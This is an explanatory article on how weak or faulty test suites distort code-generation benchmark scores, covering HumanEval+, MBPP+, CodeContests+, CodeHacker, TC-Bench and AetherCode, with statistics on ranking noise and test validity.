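
A weak test suite can distort pass@k more as k grows, because one wrong program that passes the tests is enough to count the problem as solved. Suppose a model never solves a problem correctly, but 2% of its programs pass the tests anyway. Its measured chance of success is 2% at k = 1, 18% at k = 10 and 87% at k = 100, although its true chance is zero.

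The opposite happens on problems that the model can sometimes solve. With enough attempts it will probably write a correct program anyway, so a false acceptance makes less difference. Both effects appear in Liu and colleagues' results with HumanEval's original tests and with their longer suite:

| Model | Tests | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 7B | Original | 2.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
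| StableLM 7B | Longer suite | 2.6% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| ChatGPT | Original | 69.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| ChatGPT | Longer suite | 62.5% | 82.1% | 91.1% |

The gap between the two suites grows from 0.1 to 3.9 points for StableLM, a weak model, but shrinks from 6.9 to 2.9 points for ChatGPT.

This also affects people who use tests to choose a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, simulated a user who keeps asking a model for programs until one passes HumanEval's original tests. Programs accepted after longer searches were more likely to be wrong. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so long searches happen mostly on hard problems, where more of the passing programs are wrong. Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, it was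 best to stop after five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing were free.

### Right programs that fail

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had no false rejections, because its tests came from websites with many users. Users would probably complain if a website rejected correct programs, but a benchmark that copies the tests may not copy the website's way of comparing outputs.

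*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from TACO, another collection of contest problems. The task is to divide one whole number by another, with an allowed error of 0.001. A Qwen model wrote a correct program that prints ten decimal places. The program passes the official tests but fails TACO's, because they compare its output with the expected text character by character.

Many problems also have several correct outputs. *LiveCodeBench* and *OJBench* leave such problems out because grading them requires an output checker. CodeContests, an older collection, includes some but accepts only one output for each test. Some of its automatically generated inputs break the problem's rules, for example by using zero where the description promises a positive number. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems, at least one of the dataset's supposedly correct Python solutions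 failed its tests. With more attempts, a model may happen to produce the output that the test expects, so these errors can lower pass@1 more than pass@100.

A program can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Large Language Monkeys* describes two software repair tasks that involve Python sets, whose order can change between runs. The reference solutions sort the elements, but some of the models' solutions don't, so they pass only when the order happens to match.

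Extra spaces and line breaks are harder to judge. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) notes that a program with correct logic and values can still get "wrong answer" for its output format. The program is at fault if the problem specifies the format exactly; otherwise, the harness is. For *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of program speed, the researchers rerun each rejected program and read the difference in output to make sure the error is in the program and not the comparison.

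Whether a program passes can also depend on the speed of the computer running it. EvalPlus advises users with slow machines to raise the time limits if their results vary a lot. Basing the limit on the reference solution's running time helps if both programs run on the same machine. *PROBE* (2026) allows three times as long as the slowest reference solution takes on its longest test. If the limit is generous, its exact value usually matters little. When *EffiBench-X* (2025) halved its limit from 10 seconds to 5, the ranking of models didn't change.

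Computing resources matter more when a model works inside a full computer environment, installing software and running its own tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between scores with the least and most resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scarce resources can prevent a model from finishing its work, so not all of this gap is grading error.

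Missing software can make a correct program crash. The first line of HumanEval's `longest` function refers to `List` and `Optional`, which Python recognises only after an import. If the harness extracts the function without the import line above it, the program crashes in versions of Python before 3.14, which look up these names as soon as the function is defined. Changes in outside software can also break a benchmark after its release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re list this among the defects that accumulate in benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, along with faulty instructions and tests. They found some defect in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing the defects raised the scores of the 19 systems they tested by up to 12 percentage points but left the ranking almost unchanged.

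## What did HumanEval+ change, and what happened to the scores?

HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's 164 problems but raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. With these tests, GPT-4's score in 2023 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Liu and colleagues built the larger suite with their EvalPlus software.

### Generating the inputs

EvalPlus first asks ChatGPT for about 30 inputs per problem. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing tests and an instruction to write interesting inputs. A language model helps because inputs often have to follow a rule. If a function expects a palindrome, for example, a program that strings random letters together will rarely produce one. But ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write a thousand inputs for every problem, so Liu and colleagues used its inputs as seeds for a simpler program.

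That program repeatedly picks an input at random, makes a small change and adds the result to the pool, so later changes can build on earlier ones. It has an hour per problem to produce 1,000 new inputs. Liu and colleagues call the method type-aware mutation because the change depends on the kind of data:

- For a number, add or subtract 1.
- For text, remove, repeat or alter a piece of it.
- For a list, remove or repeat an item, or insert an altered copy of one.

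The program also collects values that have appeared in other inputs and reuses them.

Small input changes like these can expose serious errors. The wrong version of `largest_divisor` that halves even numbers passes HumanEval's test with an input of 100. Subtracting 1 gives 99, for which the program returns 1 instead of 33.

ChatGPT's `common` function for problem 58 can fail to keep its output sorted, yet it passes a HumanEval test with the lists `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]`. If a mutation copied the 8 into the second list, the correct answer would be `[2, 3, 4, 8]`, but the function would return `[8, 2, 3, 4]`.

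### Discarding unfair inputs

Mutation can also produce inputs that the problem was never meant to cover. For example, repeatedly subtracting 1 from an input to `largest_divisor` eventually gives 1, which has no positive divisor smaller than itself. The reference solution might crash or return something arbitrary on that input, and a correct program could fail for behaving differently.

Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a condition on the input, such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it. Contracts could also go into the prompt, because many problem descriptions don't specify which inputs are allowed.

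The number of tests still varies a lot. Half of the problems have more than about 980, but one has only 12.

### Comparing two programs

EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs, a method called differential testing. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. HumanEval already did this for four problems, with over 100 tests each. Without those tests, HumanEval averages 7.3 tests per problem instead of 9.6.

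When two programs give different outputs, either could be wrong, so the method needs a reliable reference solution. Liu and colleagues found the 18 defects in HumanEval's solutions by comparing the originals with their own rewritten versions in the same way. In problem 124, the date checker, adding a pair of brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes the faulty line.

Differential testing can't find a mistake that both programs share, and problems with several right answers still need an output checker. In problem 32, for example, the program must return one root of a polynomial that may have many, so the grader has to substitute the returned number into the polynomial and check that the result is close to zero. EvalPlus's change log lists fixes to this problem in three releases.

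The extra tests take little time to run, partly because the grader stops at a program's first failure. According to the EvalPlus documentation, grading 200 attempts at every problem takes 2 to 10 minutes with 64 parallel processes.

### The scores in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows results for eight of them, with one answer per problem and no randomness in how the model chose its words:

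| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 | 13.3% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 | 11.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 | 17.6% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 10 | 18.5% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 | 23.1% |
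| StableLM 7B | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0 | 0% |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores. GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 problems and the new tests on 125, so 20 of its accepted programs were wrong, assuming the added tests are right.

The paper's abstract reports that HumanEval+ reduces pass@k "by up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are relative falls, and no model lost 19 percentage points. They are the largest falls the paper reports for pass@1 and pass@100 when researchers sampled many programs per problem. A relative fall can sound worse than it is. InCoder had the largest in the single-answer results, at 23.1%, but it solved only six fewer problems, 20 instead of 26. GPT-4 lost the most percentage points, at 12.2.

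EvalPlus's developers suggest that a smaller drop in score indicates more rigorous code. That is reasonable for two models with similar scores, such as Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT, but it doesn't hold across the whole table. StableLM lost nothing only because it had solved so few problems. It passed the original tests on four, and all four programs also passed the new tests.

### Did the ranking change?

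Liu and colleagues also reported that the new tests corrected the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval, but both narrowly beat it on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama solved 110 of the HumanEval+ problems, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 106 and ChatGPT 104.

With only 164 problems, chance can easily produce gaps like these. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error of its score is

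√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 10.8 points, or 18 problems.

This calculation treats the two scores as if the models had answered different problems. They answered the same ones, so a paired test is more sensitive. It considers only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. Eval-Arena, a project that compares models question by question, ran paired tests on thousands of model pairs. The smallest significant difference it found on HumanEval+ was 6.7 points, or 11 problems.

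Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Eval Arena* documentation explains why smaller differences aren't statistically significant. Two models with similar scores always disagree on at least about 20 problems. Suppose Phind-CodeLlama and ChatGPT disagreed on exactly 20. A six-problem lead would then be a 13 to 7 split, and 20 fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 26% of the time. With more disagreements, the same lead would be even weaker evidence. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's two-problem lead is almost no evidence of a real difference.

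Averaging many attempts at each problem removes much of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that a paired comparison on HumanEval can typically detect a difference of about 8 points from single answers, but 2 to 4 points from averages. Liu and colleagues did sample many programs per problem, and their average scores give a different picture:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
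|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 61.6% | 54.5% |

The three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, with Phind-CodeLlama first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder-CodeLlama well behind. Phind-CodeLlama's lead over ChatGPT grew from 2.2 points on HumanEval to 4.5 on HumanEval+, which could be a real difference that the original tests partly missed. But the comparison favours the two open models, because Liu and colleagues report the best of four randomness settings for them and tried only one for ChatGPT.

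So the evidence for a corrected ranking is weak. The original tests had accepted 16 wrong programs from ChatGPT and 7 from Phind-CodeLlama. This finding is better supported because it doesn't depend on how well either model would do on other problems.

Adding more tests per problem can't make up for having few problems. Eval-Arena also measures how clearly a benchmark separates larger models from smaller ones in the same family, relative to the noise. When model size doubles, the median signal-to-noise ratio is 1.12 on HumanEval and 0.50 on HumanEval+. In some families, including Claude 3 and CodeGen2, larger models still score below smaller ones on HumanEval+.

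### Which tests catch the errors?

Most of the 764 tests are redundant. Liu and colleagues showed this by keeping the original tests and adding only as many of the new ones as they needed to meet a chosen standard. They tried three standards:

- **Branch coverage.** A branch is one of the paths that a program can take at a condition. The reduced suite must run every branch that the full suite runs.
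- **Mutation testing.** The researchers make many copies of the reference solution, each with one small error, such as `<` changed to `<=`. The reduced suite must catch every faulty copy (a mutant) that the full suite catches. Here mutation changes the program, whereas type-aware mutation changes the input.
- **Other models' errors.** The reduced suite must catch every wrong program from other models that the full suite catches. The researchers left out the programs of whichever model they were about to grade.

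They then graded several models with each reduced suite:

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder 15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% |
| Kept for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Kept for catching mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 32.9% |
| Kept for catching other models' errors | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| Kept for all three | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
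| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

The full suite catches 20 of GPT-4's programs that the original tests accepted. Of those 20, the suite for branch coverage catches 4, the suite for detecting mutants catches 9, and the suite for detecting other models' errors catches 16.

Coverage is a poor way to choose tests because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. ChatGPT's `common` has no branches, so any test runs all of it, including the faulty last line. Catching mutants is a harder standard because the test must produce a different output on the mutant than on the original code. With almost the same number of tests, the suite chosen to catch mutants found more than twice as many of GPT-4's errors as the suite chosen for coverage.

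But changing one symbol in a correct program rarely imitates the mistakes a model may make, such as misreading the problem or choosing a method that fails on unusual inputs. Choosing tests that have caught other models' mistakes works better, since models tend to fail on the same inputs. Part of the advantage may come from the number of tests, because this standard adds about four per problem and the other two add fewer than two.

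Tests chosen this way could become less effective as models improve. Of the wrong programs that the full suite caught, they caught all 8 of StarCoder's, 13 of ChatGPT's 16 and 16 of GPT-4's 20. The numbers are small, but the strongest model plausibly makes some mistakes that weaker ones don't.

A newer experiment looks at much smaller suites. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, chose three tests for each of 180 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They picked the three that caught the most wrong programs in one collection, the three that caught the fewest, and three at random. They then tried each suite on a second collection, in which the errors were of different kinds:

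| How the three tests were chosen | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Caught the most in the first collection | 92.3% |
| At random | 91.3% |
| Caught the fewest in the first collection | 62.0% |

Carefully selected tests caught barely more errors than randomly chosen ones, but a bad choice of three tests missed more than a third of the errors. These figures are weak evidence about the errors HumanEval+ was built to find. Of the 1,236 programs in the second collection, 1,232 were mutants and only four came from models. Every program also had to fail at least one of the problem's original public examples to be included. HumanEval+ is most useful for detecting wrong programs that pass the original tests, and those are likely to be much harder to catch.

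### MBPP+

Liu's team later extended MBPP in the same way. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as the original, which had three per problem. Its problems come from a cleaned-up set of 427, and the first version used 399 of them.

Scores fell about as much as with HumanEval+. In an early copy of EvalPlus's leaderboard data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo drops from 83.5% to 70.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 82.5% to 69.7%, and Gemini Pro from 72.9% to 57.9%.

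Errors in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. In April 2024 the EvalPlus team removed 21 of the 399 problems, most or all of them because MBPP's own tests were wrong, and advised users to expect scores about 4 points higher. Scores would rise by roughly that much if models had been failing all 21. For example, a model that solved 75% of the 399 problems but none of those 21 would score 79% on the remaining 378.

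Eval-Arena then looked for further errors among problems that better models tended to fail and weaker ones tended to pass. One of its researchers read the ten most suspicious problems in MBPP and MBPP+ and judged seven faulty. One had a wrong reference answer, three had an example that contradicted the instructions, and three were underspecified. EvalPlus corrected the reference solutions for three of the seven in June 2024.

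Two of the faulty problems also gave some evidence of memorisation. A few older models produced the same incorrect solutions that are stored in the dataset, while most other models answered correctly. A model is unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the older models had probably seen the solutions in training.

Other faults probably remain. In Eval-Arena's data, 9.5% of the problems in MBPP+ (about 36) are not solved by any model, compared with 2.4% (about 9) under the original tests. It seems more likely that some of the added tests require behaviour the problems don't specify than that they made about 27 beginner-level problems too hard for every model.

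Recent results also suggest that unclear descriptions lower scores. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. On MBPP+, it scored 70.8% from the descriptions alone, 74.1% when the prompt also showed up to three example inputs, and 79.5% when it showed the expected outputs as well. Expected outputs show details such as the order or format of the result, which a one-sentence description may omit. On HumanEval+, where descriptions are usually longer, the model scored 89.6% without examples and 94.3% with them.

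MBPP+ has more than twice as many problems as HumanEval+, so it separates models better. Eval-Arena's smallest significant difference is 4.2 points on MBPP+, compared with 6.7 on HumanEval+. Larger models also scored higher on MBPP+ in every model family the project checked.

### Errors that remain in HumanEval+

HumanEval+ also needed fixes after its 2023 release. EvalPlus's change log lists about 18 problems whose contracts, inputs or reference solutions the team corrected, several more than once. The EvalPlus documentation gives GPT-4's score as 76.8%, which is one more problem solved than in the paper. A correction to the tests could explain such a difference, so researchers need to report which version they used. The current version is 0.1.10.

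Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gives the most detailed recent check of HumanEval's 164 original solutions. Farrag measured how often language models reject correct programs in code review, and so first had to establish which programs were correct. Seventeen of the solutions failed version 0.1.10 of HumanEval+, close to the 18 defects that Liu and colleagues had reported, and the tests couldn't assess another four.

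Farrag also ran versions of the 164 programs with planted bugs. Twelve of these passed the ordinary tests released with the programs, but only five passed HumanEval+. Four of those five still met the written requirements, so HumanEval+ missed only one faulty program.

Farrag checked each disputed program against the written requirements. The 34 cases came from HumanEval, MBPP and a smaller benchmark called QuixBugs:

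| Finding | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program was defective | 19 |
| The requirements left the input or the right answer open | 8 |
| The program was labelled buggy but met its requirements | 4 |
| The test expected the wrong output | 3 |

When a trusted program fails a stronger test, the test is usually right. In two HumanEval problems, however, an example in the description conflicts with the benchmark's expected output, so a model that follows the example will fail.

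The problems with MBPP+ were more basic. Farrag found MBPP+ tests for 35 of the 91 MBPP problems in the study but did not use the tests for four of those problems, because the reference solution failed MBPP's own assertions or took a different number of inputs. For another problem, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check, so differential testing couldn't detect it.

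HumanEval+ also still accepts some defective programs, including HumanEval's original solution to problem 141. Farrag then searched more widely for failing inputs, concentrating on programs that a model had rejected in review. The search brought the total to 79 defective programs out of 424 that had passed their tests.

That figure isn't an error rate for HumanEval+, because at least 28 of the 79 were Java translations with separate tests, and 29 failed only at the limits of what a number type can hold. But some of the methods that exposed these defects could improve a test suite. Useful inputs included very large whole numbers, text with accented or non-Latin characters, and lists with repeated values. Farrag confirmed 39 of the defective programs by re-examining rejected code, and a reviewing model had already named the defect in 29 of those.

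### Scores near the ceiling

By 2026 the strongest models had almost exhausted HumanEval+. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of business tasks, includes HumanEval+ scores for eight models on both benchmarks, based on five attempts per problem:

| Model | HumanEval+ | 95% interval | Business tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 92.0–98.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 91.1–97.8% | 58.3% |
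| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.5–97.6% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 90.6–96.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.3% | 89.3–96.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 89.2–96.1% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6% | 88.8–96.0% | 59.2% |
| o3-pro | 90.7% | 86.2–94.8% | 19.3% |

The paper doesn't report scores on the original HumanEval, but HumanEval+ requires a program to pass both the original and the added tests, so a model's HumanEval score must be between its HumanEval+ score and 100%. The gap is therefore at most 4.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and 9.3 for o3-pro. In 2023 it was 12.2 points for GPT-4 and 9.8 for ChatGPT. The smaller gap could be explained by better code or by training on these problems, which have been public for years.

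The eight scores span only 4.5 points, and all the intervals overlap. The same models span 47 points on the business tasks. HumanEval+ can still show that a model is much weaker than these eight, but it can't reliably rank the eight.

Even repeating an evaluation can change a score by that much. The researchers ran four older OpenAI models on HumanEval+ and compared the results with the published EvalPlus leaderboard. The scores differed by 0.6 to 4.9 points. In their own test environment, GPT-4o-mini solved 137 problems in one run and 140 in another, although they had set the model to minimise randomness. GPT-4o solved 139, so which model ranked higher depended on the run.

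Giving the eight models a Python interpreter and telling them to test their solutions before answering made little difference, changing their scores by between −1.0 and +1.7 points. Running a program helps only if the model thinks of an input that makes it fail and knows what the output should be.

GPT-5.4 solved 159 of the 164 problems at least once in five attempts. With only five unsolved, a few wrong expected outputs or ambiguous descriptions could account for a large share of the failures.

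## What makes a test suite strong enough for contest programming?

Contest problems are harder to test than the short functions in HumanEval. The official tests are often secret. According to *VeriContest* (2026), neither LeetCode nor Codeforces releases them. Inputs may have to obey complicated rules, and some must be large enough to expose programs that are correct but too slow. Many problems also have more than one correct output.

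Suppose a contestant is given a list of tasks, with rules about which must come before which, and has to find an order for doing them all, called a topological sort. With four tasks and the rules "1 before 3", "2 before 3" and "3 before 4", the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4 are both right. In a valid input, the rules never form a cycle, such as 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, because then no order would exist.

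A good test suite for this problem needs three programs:

- A generator produces inputs, such as a long chain of tasks, tasks with no rules at all, or a random set of rules at the maximum size. It can produce a million tasks, far more than a language model could write out directly.
- An input validator checks that each input keeps the problem's promises. Here it would reject any input with a cycle.
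- An output checker decides whether a program's answer is acceptable. Here it would check that every task appears exactly once and that the order obeys every rule. Storing all the right answers is hopeless, since even ten tasks with no rules have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The validator filters out invalid inputs, as the contracts do in EvalPlus. A correct program might crash or run forever on an invalid input, such as a graph with a cycle when the problem rules cycles out. Since a program has to pass every test, adding even one invalid input can make a suite worse by causing the harness to reject every correct solution to a problem.

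### A third of the tests were invalid

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a collection of contest problems for DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode. The researchers made extra tests by mutating existing inputs, much as EvalPlus later did. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 outputs matched. They estimated that the added tests and some filtering cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

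But 30 correct programs can agree on an input that the problem doesn't allow. If a problem limits n to 1,000, they may all give the same output for n = 1,001, while another correct program that reserved space for exactly 1,000 items crashes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests with input validators, and only 67.1% passed. They then measured how well the tests separated correct programs from incorrect ones, using 1.72 million submissions from contestants to 10,166 problems. The submissions were already labelled correct or incorrect, with up to 100 of each kind per problem.

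On more than 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, but any suite that rejects almost everything would do that. Wang and colleagues attribute the false rejections to invalid inputs and missing output checkers. AlphaCode's 4% figure couldn't have revealed them because it measures only false acceptances.

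### How CodeContests+ makes its tests

Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests, using language models to write the three programs for each problem:

1. One model lists the rules for inputs and the mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes a generator, with about 20 commands that produce inputs of different sizes and kinds.
2. Another model writes a validator. If the validator rejects one of the sample inputs in the problem description, the model has to correct it.
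3. The validator checks the generated inputs. If any break a rule, the first model receives the error message and revises the generator.
4. A known correct solution produces the expected outputs.
5. A third model chooses a ready-made output checker, such as one that allows small rounding differences, or writes a new one if the problem has several right answers.

The sample inputs can expose a validator that is too strict, but not one that omits a rule. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect such omissions.

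The new tests were much better. The researchers counted the problems on which recall and the true negative rate were both above a given threshold, such as 90%. The largest version of CodeContests+, with an average of 98 tests per problem, had almost twice as many of these problems as CodeContests, which has 101 tests per problem. Even the smallest version, with 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more than CodeContests.

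Two later studies measured average rates. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, used the released suites unchanged on 7,538 problems. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, removed invalid tests first. The *CodeHacker* figures here cover 1,000 problems that don't need a special output checker.

| Suite | Study | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Zhou and colleagues | 53.7% | 92.3% |
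| CodeContests+ | Zhou and colleagues | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| CodeContests, valid tests only | Shi and colleagues | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| CodeContests+, valid tests only | Shi and colleagues | 96.0% | 85.7% |

CodeContests' apparent strictness in the first row probably comes from its invalid tests, which reject correct and incorrect programs alike. With only valid tests, it accepts almost every correct program and nearly a quarter of the incorrect ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and submissions.

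The studies also report different rates at which CodeContests+ rejects correct programs. Differences in programming language, time limits or output checkers might explain this, but invalid tests can't, since Shi and colleagues found that 99.7% of its tests were valid. They graded only C++ programs and copied Codeforces's own compiler settings, so their setup was probably closer to the one that produced the labels.

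Better tests also helped in training, though not by much. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, once with CodeContests and once with the problems in CodeContests+ on which both rates were at least 90%. The model got a reward only if its program passed every test. They then compared the two versions on LiveCodeBench, averaging 15 attempts per problem:

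| Trained with | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

Averaging over attempts doesn't remove the luck involved in a single training run with each dataset.

### Validators and checkers have bugs too

Shi and colleagues found faulty validators in CodeContests+. One Codeforces problem describes memory blocks of size 2<sup>b</sup>, where b can be zero. The validator required b to be at least 1, so the suite could never test a program on a block of size 1 and could accept one that fails on that case. Another problem allows at most 100,000 friendships among 2,000 people, but its validator accepted inputs with nearly two million. A correct program fast enough for the real limit could run out of time on such an input and be wrongly rejected.

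Output checkers seem to be harder to write. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write checkers for 700 problems that needed one. They counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated tests. Only 334 checkers were valid at first, and 426 (61%) were valid after a model reviewed and repaired them.

Shi and colleagues instead had a language model attack each validator and checker before using it. To attack a validator, the model writes an invalid input that the validator might accept and an unusual valid input that it might reject. To attack a checker, the model writes a wrong output that looks correct and a correct output that differs from the stored one. Whenever an attack succeeds, the model rewrites the faulty program and tries again. A second model verifies the supposedly correct outputs, because a mistake there could lead to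 a checker that accepts wrong answers. Human experts had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

### Tests aimed at a single program

In some Codeforces contests, participants can try to "hack" each other's programs by reading the code and choosing an input that makes it fail. The CodeHacker system automates this with a language model, which reads a submission, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and calculates whether a number could overflow or a loop could take too long. The model then writes a generator for an input that should make the program fail. The hack counts only if the validator accepts the input, a trusted solution passes the new test, and the submission fails it.

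Attacks on hashing show why reading the program helps. Some programs compare long strings by calculating a short number, or hash, for each and comparing the numbers. This usually works, but two different strings can have the same hash. With about four billion possible hashes, a set of roughly 75,000 random strings has an even chance of containing two that match. An ordinary random test is very unlikely to include a matching pair, but CodeHacker can search for one and put it in the input. Only about 0.4% of submissions used this kind of hash, and CodeHacker broke all of them.

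The system works much better with models that reason at length. Using DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.8% of its target programs with the model's reasoning mode on, but only 23.8% with it off.

Shi and colleagues added the successful hacks to CodeContests+ to make CodeContests++. On problems that don't need a special checker, this raised the true negative rate from 85.7% to 96.3% and lowered recall by less than 0.2 points. But CodeHacker had targeted submissions that the earlier suite wrongly accepted, so the new rate depends heavily on programs that the tests were written to break. It may be lower for other programs.

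Scores on newly written programs are better evidence. With the added tests, DeepSeek V3.2's pass@1 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs had been wrong. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, losing about 7% of its accepted programs. Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the two were only 0.2 points apart before and after.

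They also trained Qwen3-4B with each suite and tested it on 287 LiveCodeBench problems. Their percentages correspond to 122 problems solved on the first attempt before this training, 126 after training with CodeContests+, and 134 after training with CodeContests++. The result is encouraging, but the eight-problem difference between the two suites could easily be due to chance.

### How many tests are enough?

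When a program has to pass every test, adding a test can lower a model's score but never raise it. In the OJBench paper, scores fall as the number of tests increases, but invalid tests would also lower scores, so the fall alone doesn't show that the later tests were good. Better evidence is that the tests, about 32 per problem on average, come from contest organisers, and that the researchers checked them against contestants' correct programs. Even strong models such as o4-mini wrote programs that passed some of these tests and failed others, so a smaller suite would have overstated their scores.

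Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to work out how many tests a problem needs. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and enter 1 where the program fails. One of their examples has four programs and four tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
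| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so we can work out a program's result on test 3 from its results on the other two. The rank of the table is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, each column that can be calculated by adding or subtracting multiples of the remaining ones. Here the rank is 3, and tests 1, 2 and 4 catch all four programs.

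The remaining tests catch every program in the table that the full suite catches. If a program passed all the remaining tests, its row would contain only zeros in those columns. Every other column is a combination of those columns, so the rest of the row would also be zeros, and the program would pass the full suite.

The rank is an upper limit, and fewer tests may be enough. In the example, tests 3 and 4 catch all four programs on their own.

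Luo and colleagues used this method to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods of writing tests. They first removed wrong programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any suite would catch them. For each problem, they then kept a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, choosing ones that failed on different tests. This left 9,347 programs for 877 problems. The average rank is about 11, so an average of about 11 well-chosen tests per problem would catch them all.

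A benchmark may still need more than 11 tests, because Luo and colleagues needed the official suite and a large collection of wrong programs to choose theirs, and someone writing tests for a new problem has neither. The best test-writing method they tried caught 63% of the wrong programs in TC-Bench. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the wrong programs in the unfiltered collection but only slightly more than half of those in TC-Bench. A high true negative rate on ordinary submissions may therefore mostly reflect wrong programs that are easy to catch.

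TC-Bench also leaves out some difficulties of contest problems. It has no problems with several right answers, and all its wrong programs were officially rejected for wrong output, not for running out of time.

### What does a perfect record prove?

*AetherCode* (2025) describes a benchmark of 456 problems from major contests. Its tests accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one in a collection of more than 30,000 human solutions. The researchers began with the method from CodeContests+ and checked the validators by hand. They then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests against the incorrect programs that still passed.

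Some benchmarks avoid writing tests by submitting models' programs to Codeforces, which runs them on its official suite. AetherCode rejected this approach because Codeforces forbids automated access to its judging pages and limits how often users can submit.

AetherCode guarantees only 20 wrong programs per problem. If these are a random sample of the errors that programmers make, a suite that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.86<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05. With 50 wrong programs, the limit is about 6%. Even these limits are too optimistic when experts have written tests to catch those particular programs, because catching them is then weaker evidence that the suite will catch other errors. Because a small collection might not be enough, AetherCode also had a team of ICPC gold medallists review the tests for every problem.

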